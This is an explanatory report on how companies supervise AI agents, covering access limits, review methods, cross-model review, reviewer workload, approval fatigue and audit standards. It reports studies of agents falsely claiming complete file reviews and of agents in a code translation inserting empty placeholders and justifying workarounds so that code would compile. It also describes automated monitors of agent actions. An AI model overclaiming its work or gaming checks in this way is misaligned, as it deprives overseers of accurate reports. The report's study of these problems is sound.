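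The second case concerns Amazon's retail site. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that an internal document had linked a series of incidents to changes made with generative AI, and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers. The rule remains unconfirmed, though it is often cited as an example of a company tightening control over its agents.

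Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, restricting what the agent could change wouldn't have prevented the incident, because a person made the change. Amazon also says its systems let the error have a broader impact than they should have. Limiting how far any single change can spread, whoever makes it, would have been more useful here.

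### What tight access costs

Tight limits make an agent slower and less useful. In the refund example, suppose the shop gets 60 refund requests a day, of which 24 are for up to $20, 24 are for between $20 and $50, and 12 are for more. If each approval takes three minutes of an employee's time, at $30 an hour, lowering the agent's limit from $50 to $20 adds 24 approvals a day, which take 72 minutes and cost $36.

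If the 24 refunds average $35, they total $840. The lower limit saves money only if the employee stops more than $36 in wrong refunds, or about 4.3% of the total. Below that error rate, the shop would do better to let the agent pay and check a sample afterward. This calculation leaves out the time customers spend waiting, which also counts against the lower limit. It covers everyday mistakes, while the daily cap limits the damage on the rare day when the agent goes badly wrong.

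Real organizations have loosened their controls for similar reasons. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025 only for its own employees and lower-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools. It later let users run the agents in a sandbox, where the agents can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. It also simplified the setup for connecting tools, which had discouraged developers. Tencent lets users relax the approval settings on low-risk projects. Neither organization says how much time users lost to the stricter rules.

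Restricting what agents can read can prevent them from spotting conflicts between teams' plans. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible. When engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can flag a marketing campaign that it might disrupt, which an agent limited to engineering files couldn't do. However, the company gives its first public-facing agent only selected data, and employees vet what outsiders write before the agent receives it.

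Strict rules can also lead people to work around them. If getting an agent its own identity takes six weeks, someone will lend it a password. NIST says that for consumer products, the secure way must also be the easy way, or people will keep sharing their logins. The same is probably true in offices, so a company that wants narrow permissions should make them quick to request and change.

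## How is an agent's work reviewed?

The payment system can stop a refund agent from exceeding its limit, but it can't check whether a $32 refund within the limit was justified. Someone has to judge that by reviewing the agent's work, and the usual ways of judging people's work don't suit an agent.

A manager who reviews a bookkeeper's reconciliation rarely checks every line. She notices whether the page is neat, whether the explanations read well, how much effort seems to have gone into it, and who did it. When a person did the work, these cues are some guide to its accuracy, because presentation and accuracy both take attention, and someone in a hurry tends to neglect both. But a language model writes a tidy table and a fluent explanation as easily for wrong figures as for right ones.

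Visible effort in an agent's work can be a sign of a problem. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes agents that began adding long comments to justify their workarounds while translating a large program. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, reasoning that the code itself must be wrong.

A good record is also weaker evidence of how an agent will perform than of how a person will. If a bookkeeper has produced clean reconciliations for five years, that is a reason to expect the same in the sixth. An agent's record applies only to one model doing one kind of task, and the vendor may replace that model next month.

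### Oversight during the work, review at the end

The FRC uses "review" to mean checking the final output. Review can catch a wrong reconciliation before anyone relies on it, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent made along the way. Oversight is the checking done during the work, and it includes reading intermediate results, authorizing an action, and choosing what the agent does next. Oversight can also save work by catching errors early. Otherwise an error may grow or change form as later steps build on it, and the agent may have to repeat the whole job.

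The FRC suggests choosing control points by considering where the output is most likely to go wrong, how much a check there would help, and how much harm an undetected error would do. Testing the parts of a system separately can show which step is weak.

Suppose an orchestrator that reconciles twelve bank accounts leaves one off its list in one job out of ten. The supervisor needs a minute to read the list before work starts, and she spots the omission nine times out of ten. Correcting it then takes another minute, while discovering it at the end costs an hour. The check saves an average of

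0.10 × 0.90 × 59 = about 5 minutes per job

and takes one. Stopping the agent after every matched line would cost far more than it saved.

A reviewer can also introduce an error at a control point. The FRC notes that a person who misunderstands the task or lacks the technical knowledge may make a bad decision there, and the agent will continue from that decision.

How thorough the final review should be depends on the other precautions. The FRC accepts a lighter review if a tool has consistently done well in testing and staff know how to use it. It suggests a more extensive one if staff write their own prompts, since central testing then covers less of what they ask the tool to do.

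### Five methods and what each one misses

According to the FRC, a reviewer should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent with itself and with what she knows of the organization, and fit for its purpose. She needs several methods to check all of these.

Tracing a claim to its source means opening the document the agent cites and checking that it supports the claim. The FRC's hypothetical firm makes this quick for board minutes by using software to divide them into passages with fixed reference numbers and requiring the tool to cite a passage for everything it includes. If the March reconciliation contains six explanations that needed judgment, and each takes three minutes to trace, the reviewer spends 18 minutes. She will find invented and distorted claims this way, but not what the agent left out, because an omission has no citation to follow.

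Reperformance means doing the work again independently and comparing the results. It can expose almost any kind of error, including omissions. But if a person redoes the whole job, the review takes as long as doing it by hand, so delegation can't save time even if she accepts every attempt. Reviewers therefore tend to redo only part of the job, such as the largest differences. Asking the agent to repeat the job takes much less of a person's time, and disagreement between the two attempts can reveal a chance error. However, an agent that misunderstands bank fees will probably make the same mistake twice. Reviewers also learn little from reperformance when several answers are acceptable, as with a letter to a customer.

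Automated tests take time to build but very little to run, so they can cover every item. They can check totals, citations, and whether amounts fall within a plausible range. A reconciliation is itself such a test, because it compares two records kept by different organizations. But an agent can pass the test without doing the job, for example by hiding a difference in a miscellaneous account.

A reviewer can also form her own view and compare the output with it. In the FRC's example, an auditor receives an AI-generated list of the main risks in a client's accounts and also identifies the risks herself. It makes sense to do this before reading the list, because a plausible list makes it harder to think of other risks. For a reconciliation, a reviewer may need only five minutes to write down what she expects, such as "two or three outstanding checks, one bank fee, nothing over $3,000". Because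 she bases this on earlier months, she will miss an error that makes March look like February. She also has to know the accounts, and a company that gives all its reconciliations to agents may eventually have nobody who does.

Omissions are hard to see because there is nothing on the page to question. To find them, the reviewer needs a list of what should be there that didn't come from the agent. The bank's list of accounts will show whether the agent covered all twelve, and a gap in the check numbers will show a missing check. This is quick when a list exists, but nobody has a list of every email that should have made the agent suspicious. The reviewer can at least use the log to see what the agent opened.

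### What is an agent's own summary worth?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to check what agents reported about their own work. The researchers gave agents five file-review jobs, including auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks of work. They planted one to four defects in each job and asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. Every model could fit all of a job's files in its context window at once.

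The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs in the main part of the study, which covered twelve models. In 409 of those 774 incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 its report didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Such reports ended 80.4% of the incomplete runs, with rates ranging from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

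The controlled part tested whether delegation changes this. Six models did the same five jobs in 1,200 further runs. The researchers required the agent to hand substantial parts of the job to subagents in half of these runs, which made it an orchestrator, and forbade delegation in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
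| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with at least one file unopened | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation improved the reviews and made misleading reports less common overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was less likely to disclose it. Most of this change came from the Claude models, whose rate of not disclosing incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 88%, while the GPT models were already near 95%. One possible explanation is that orchestrators pass on their subagents' claims without checking them, a weakness Anthropic has acknowledged in Opus 5. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook. The results don't show which explanation is right.

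In the main part of the study, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents reported only 83% of the defects whose evidence they had seen in full. In a follow-up, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, and in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step correctly, as if that were what the file contained.

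Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may encourage agents to overclaim. If graders see mainly the final report, a convincing one earns a good rating whether or not the agent did the work, and one that admits a gap may earn a worse rating.

These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. The researchers made the file collections large and scattered, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and an AI model classified the reports. Within the study, though, an agent's claim to have read every file was poor evidence that it had. Only 366 runs in the main part opened every file, while 409 others falsely claimed to have done so. Even if all 366 made that claim too, only 47% of such claims would be true.

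A supervisor can still use a summary to decide where to look. If an agent admits that it skipped something, the supervisor should take that seriously, because agents that disclosed a gap had missed 77% of the defects. The supervisor should give a claim of completeness no weight until someone has compared it with the log. Software can do most of that comparison, so it is a better use of time than asking the agent whether it is sure.

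### What can stand in for reading every line?

Some outputs are too large for anyone to read. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May 2026, Sumner supervised up to 64 agents at a time and merged the finished translation after 11 days. The change added just over a million lines. Even at a fast 500 lines an hour, one person would need a full working year to read them all.

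Sumner read a lot of the translation next to the original code, but he relied mainly on other checks. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in a third language and so didn't have to be changed to test the translation. On Linux, it makes almost 1.4 million checks that the program behaves as expected. Sumner merged the translation only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

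Two AI reviewers also examined each change in separate sessions. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another agent applied their corrections.

Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tried the whole procedure on three. When something went wrong later, he usually corrected the procedure rather than the code. For example, agents told to make the program compile began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions, and the agents stopped within a few hours. If he had corrected the placeholders by hand instead, the agents could have kept producing them.

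Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so his enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. He puts the computing cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. Independent evidence from Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic shipped the new version. He searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files, including parts of Bun. This doesn't show that the code is free of errors.

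The tests missed 19 regressions that Sumner knows of, where something that had worked before the change failed after it. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary line of code sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs that check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the line was missing there even though the developers' own version still worked. A person comparing the two programs side by side could easily have missed this too. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

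After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and addressed the findings. It also began continuously feeding generated input to the parts of Bun that interpret files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 more fixes. Some of those faults may also have been in the original code, because a faithful translation preserves mistakes.

Few companies have anything like Bun's tests. The old program already defined the right answer in most cases, and years of development had turned many of those answers into tests. A bank reconciliation can similarly be checked against the bank's records. A market analysis has no equivalent, so a reviewer has little to rely on except a close reading.

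### Can a second AI model do the review?

Bun's reviewers were also AI models, which is attractive because they are fast and cheap. The FRC accepts AI review as one precaution among several. It says that different models may have different abilities and biases, and that even the same model can usefully review its own output if the instructions give it different priorities.

The benefit depends on which errors the reviewer misses. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong and the reviewing model misses 20% of the errors. Then

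0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

of all outputs get through with an error. If the reviewer shares the preparer's blind spots and misses 80% of the errors, 4% get through. The company pays the same for the review in both cases, and most outputs arrive marked as approved.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but couldn't run any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

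| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it repaired 26 and broke 5. Claude was both the better writer and the better reviewer, but its review only brought GPT-5.5's work up to about the level of Claude's own unreviewed drafts. Having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review cost $0.44 a problem, whereas Claude working alone cost $0.23 and passed slightly more often. A company choosing between these two arrangements would do better to give the whole job to the stronger model.

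The reviewers could do damage because they rewrote the programs directly. If a reviewer only lists problems, and someone or something tests each correction before accepting it, a mistaken objection wastes time but doesn't spoil good work.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

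Some of that agreement may arise only because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might converge on them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with human forecasters. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

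The difference is large in practice. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the spread of the errors by

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

Consulting three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the spread by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Reviewing a document is a different task from forecasting or answering test questions, and the models in both studies are now old. The closest measurement is in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared between 37% and 46%, so different models' blind spots differed somewhat more. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7%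 of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that wrote it.

Much of that advantage may come from the second model being more capable, rather than from it being a different model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the writer's own model. Song also found little benefit from moving a review to a fresh session, away from the conversation that produced the work, as Sumner did. This raised the combined score for errors found and false alarms avoided from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be chance. Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and the original outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist, so nobody can recheck that side of the comparison.

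If the planted errors are typical, the mixed pair in the invented example would let through errors in 2.2% of outputs, and the two same-model reviews in 2.9%. Both rates are better than 5% but still well above 1%.

A reviewing model's access to source material may matter as much as the choice of model. A reviewer that can open the bank statement and run the calculation can find errors in a reconciliation that it and the agent's model would otherwise both accept. With only the finished reconciliation, the reviewer can judge little more than whether it sounds right.

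Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of a model and its AI judge against known answers, because judges tended to overrate weaker models whose wrong answers they shared. A company can do this by putting known errors into finished work and counting how many the reviewer finds. These errors should include mistakes the company's own agent has made, since a reviewing model may catch every typo a person plants and still miss a misunderstanding it shares with the agent.

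## How much agent work can one person supervise?

Suppose a controller reviews 100 reconciliations a month and spends 20 minutes on each, or about 33 hours. If agents double the number and each still takes 20 minutes, she needs 67 hours. At five times the original number, she needs 167 hours, which is a full-time job. Her review time then limits how much work the company can finish, however fast the agents prepare it.

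The same reasoning limits how many agents one person can keep busy. Suppose an agent works alone for W minutes on each task, and the task also takes R minutes of the supervisor's attention for briefing, questions and review. The most agents she can run without leaving any idle is

(W + R) / R.

If a task takes 40 minutes of agent work and 10 minutes of a supervisor's time, she can run five agents. If a faster model does the same work in 10 minutes, she can run only two. She finishes six tasks an hour either way, because each one needs 10 minutes of her time. Once she is fully occupied, a company can get more finished work from her only by reducing the time she spends on each task. Real supervisors will manage less than this, since several agents may need attention at once and switching between tasks takes time.

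R can fall because the agent returns better evidence, because software does some of the checking, or because the supervisor stops reading. Most evidence on what happens in practice comes from software development, where companies record every change and review.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

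| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, and the company's total volume of changes rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were larger.

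The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Visible reviewing therefore stayed about the same, and most of the extra changes got only a silent approval or an AI review. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the records don't include reading time.

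He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. Lenient reviewers merge more changes, and counts of reverts and quick fixes don't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may have dropped reviews that rarely found anything, or it may have faults that nobody has noticed yet.

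AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The company was also unusually favorable to AI use, with unlimited spending on AI tools and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers don't seem to have given them less attention.

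Studies of public projects differ on how much review changes made with AI receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes made by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human changes, even though agents' changes merged faster. A few long discussions can raise the average even when most changes get no comments, so both findings can be true.

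*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 332 active code repositories. People reviewed AI changes less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap was inconsistent when weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell in these repositories and in the paper's other samples. The evidence therefore better supports a general decline in attention per line than special leniency toward AI.

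He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise individual reviewers will make that decision, probably when they are busiest.

### More code, few more releases

A company could instead leave its human steps as they are, but then much of the gain may disappear before the work reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers using all generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

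The first and last figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents that work alone can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. A simplified one-stage version of their model, giving both equal weight, shows how strong this limit is:

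Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

X is the output that AI speeds up, H is human effort and Y is finished work, and all three start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even with unlimited X, Y rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change these percentages.

Hiring reviewers might not remove the limit, because people also have to test the product, prepare the release and decide what is worth building. The extra commits may also be worth less than the earlier ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose overall across four marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any marketplace. The data leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

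Neither study shows an organization that doubled its output and went on reviewing every item as carefully as before.

### Do people read what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the experiment with ALEX-3, some managers were more or less careful depending on how the researchers had described the preparer. How carefully people check may also depend on how often someone asks for their approval.

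Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

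An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results to explain why it was turning the classifier on by default. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. The decline over a session fits what people say about approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

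In normal use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something different. Still, people seem to think harder about an occasional proposal they can understand than about a command that follows dozens of others. This is a reason to ask for approval at only a few points, where people have a real decision to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

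Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of its coding agent change how they supervise it as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and that share rises with experience. Interruptions rise too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

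Watching and interrupting may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but one person can't watch ten at once. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The figures measure how often users interrupt, but not how many serious errors they catch.

### The strain of watching

For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had ever experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

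Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro puts the rate of "brain fry" at 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and around 9% among managers and leaders. Managers may be better at delegating, or they may oversee fewer agents.

A single survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired. The survey asked whether respondents had "ever" felt this fatigue, so the results include people who felt it only once. Respondents described their own errors and fatigue, so the results don't measure whether tired supervisors missed more of the agents' mistakes. The survey also counted reading and interpreting a language model's text as oversight, along with watching agents.

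The survey also linked using AI for routine, repetitive work to less burnout, though not to less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association. An agent that takes over matching bank lines could make a bookkeeper's month more bearable but still leave her tired from checking its explanations.

Agents' "confidently wrong outputs" are one likely source of the strain. In Asana's 2025 survey, six in ten of the office workers who managed agents said such outputs made their jobs harder, according to ITPro.

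### How many agents do people run?

The figures people give are anecdotal. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, told the Financial Times columnist in The Irish Times that he had learned to run no more than two or three agents at once, though he had heard people say that engineers should use ten. In Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, the chief executive of Daytona, a startup with 30 employees, says its 16 engineers oversee an average of about five agents each. Sumner supervised up to 64 while translating Bun, but they were all working on one job, and a large test suite did much of the checking.

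The difference between 3 and 64 probably depends more on the work than on the person. R is small if a test can reject most bad results before anyone sees them, and much larger if every result is a letter to a customer that someone has to read. A company can estimate its own limit by recording how much time people spend attending to each task over a week or two.

Anthropic's internal figures are much larger. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure doesn't show how many people set those agents to work, so it isn't evidence that anyone supervises thousands of them.

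No group of people could watch that many agents directly, so Anthropic uses software for most of the monitoring. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. If each took half an hour to read, reviewing them would take 25 hours a week.

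These are the company's own figures, and the low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses some of it. The monitor checks for threats and harmful behavior but doesn't establish whether an agent's analysis is right, so the people who assigned the work still have to review it. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. A small company could also have software screen its agents' actions, but that would save little of the time its staff spend judging results.

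### Can people review work they no longer do?

Most people who review agents' work learned to judge it by doing that work themselves, and some no longer do it. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Decoder hadn't written any code for about five months, and Daytona's chief executive says the company's employees no longer write code. Their skills may last for years, or may fade unnoticed because the person whose judgment is getting worse is also the one approving the work.

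The research that He and colleagues review gives some support to both views. One study found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. Another found that the ability to evaluate and correct AI output was still concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widened the gap. But a controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain. He and colleagues cite a conceptual framework for the claim that long reliance on AI erodes skill, which is weaker support than measuring the same people over time.

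AI may have had the opposite effect on the managers in their own data. Adopting AI raised the output of the company's managers by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at different levels. He and colleagues suggest that managers who had produced little code were contributing again. The group included only 42 managers, and a large percentage increase is easier from a low starting point. It is also unclear how much practice a manager gets when the agent writes most of the code. Still, a controller who hasn't prepared a reconciliation in ten years might understand the accounts better after working through one with an agent.

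Junior staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. A new bookkeeper learns by matching lines, getting some wrong and hearing from her reviewer why. If an agent does the matching, she loses both the practice and the corrections. Code review teaches developers as well as catching errors. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so developers got less teaching per change.

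Newcomers to a project may get even less review. In *On Autopilot?*, AI-assisted changes from developers who owned little of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. These developers would probably benefit most from a reviewer's comments. An agent can also make anyone's work look competent, so a supervisor can't tell from the finished work what a junior understands.

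Juniors may also benefit from AI. According to He and colleagues' review, less experienced workers gained the most from it in writing and customer support. An agent can also explain an odd entry at any hour, without making the person who asked feel foolish. But someone who does a task better with help may still be unable to do it, or judge it, alone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. Opinions like these, from staff at a company that makes the tools, can't show whether people are learning less.

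A company can keep some of the practice without spending much time on it. For example, a junior bookkeeper could reconcile one of the twelve accounts by hand each month before seeing the agent's version, then explain any differences to her manager. This would take two hours a month and would also check the agent's work on that account. The suggestion is untested, but the exercise would at least show the manager what the junior can do.

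### What happens to managers' jobs and pay?

Employees who use agents take on management tasks, even if they aren't managers. Entrepreneur describes employees who now instruct agents, check their work and answer for it, without a raise or a new title. One of them, the engineer Sinda Khenine, also manages people at Electrolux and says overseeing agents can be more demanding than managing people. Agents need a lot of setup, and she has to keep deciding whether to rerun a job or finish it. She also spends less time on the engineering that attracted her to the profession.

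Kit Krugman, the chief people officer of the supply-chain software company Altana, makes the opposite comparison in The Irish Times, calling people "much more highly volatile than agents". Both comparisons are probably right about different parts of the job. An agent doesn't get upset about feedback, but it can work day and night, producing output that needs checking.

Companies can also reorganize around the slow steps. Demirer told Eastwood that they should make teams smaller and put more people on the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. In an accounts department, this might mean fewer people preparing reconciliations and more investigating the differences. The company would have to retrain the preparers and find experienced reviewers, who are likely to be in short supply.

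Managers' pay often depends on how many people they manage. A finance manager who replaces four of her eight bookkeepers with agents would have a smaller job on paper, even if supervising the agents takes more of her time. The human resources executives and specialists interviewed for the column in The Irish Times agreed that companies wouldn't cut existing managers' pay for managing fewer people. Krugman expects companies to rethink pay altogether, because if everyone manages agents, everyone has some management responsibility. These are the views of a few people, and the column gives no data on what companies have paid.

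Basing a manager's pay on the number of agents instead of people would work poorly, since she could start ten more agents in a few minutes. Paying her for the amount of work she accepts could be worse, because it would reward approving work without reading it. The software company's target had a similar weakness, because counting merged changes measured the faster output but not the thinner review. It would probably make more sense to base her pay on how much harm an error in her area could do and how much judgment it takes to catch one. Employers already consider these factors when they set pay for other responsible jobs, though both are harder to measure than headcount.

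## Which controls used by accounting firms carry over to agents?

Accounting firms deal with two sets of controls. One set applies to their own staff, such as a manager's review of a junior's workpapers, and helps keep the firm from issuing a wrong opinion. The other belongs to the clients they audit, such as a rule that the employee who approves an invoice can't also pay it. Auditors test client controls but don't operate them. A company that uses agents can borrow from both the firm's controls, which mostly concern whether work is right, and the clients' controls, which often concern whether money goes where it should.

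Each of these controls depends on people behaving in a certain way. If an agent behaves differently, a company can keep performing the control every month without catching much.

### Supervision scaled to risk and ability

The PCAOB's supervision standard, AS 1201, scales supervision to the preparer's ability and to "the risks of material misstatement", meaning the risk of errors big enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's counterpart, *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (ISA 220), requires the partner in charge to fit supervision and review to the circumstances of the audit and the resources available. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021) adopts the same text.

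Scaling supervision to risk carries over unchanged, because a wrong figure in a large account does the same harm whether a person or an agent produced it. Scaling it to ability is harder, because this assumes that ability is fairly steady and that a supervisor can judge it from someone's background. ISA 220 suggests considering experience with similar audits, knowledge of the industry and the ability to exercise skepticism. An agent would appear to have excellent industry knowledge, since its model has learned from text about most industries, but it might still use the wrong exchange rate.

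A measured error rate for each kind of task is a better guide. If past checks show that a payables agent gets 1% of domestic invoices and 20% of foreign ones wrong, a supervisor could sample the domestic invoices and have someone check every foreign one. She would need to measure the rates again after a model update, whereas she wouldn't retest a bookkeeper every few months.

As worded, ISA 220 treats an agent as a tool rather than as someone to supervise. It defines the audit team as partners, staff and "any other individuals who perform audit procedures". Software is a "technological resource", and the partner may consider whether it works as intended and whether people are competent to use it. The standard also warns that misusing such tools can lead to overreliance on what they produce. The IAASB issued this text in December 2020, before agents could carry out a whole test. A company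 would probably do best to apply both sets of rules, testing the agent as it would software and reviewing its results as it would a junior's.

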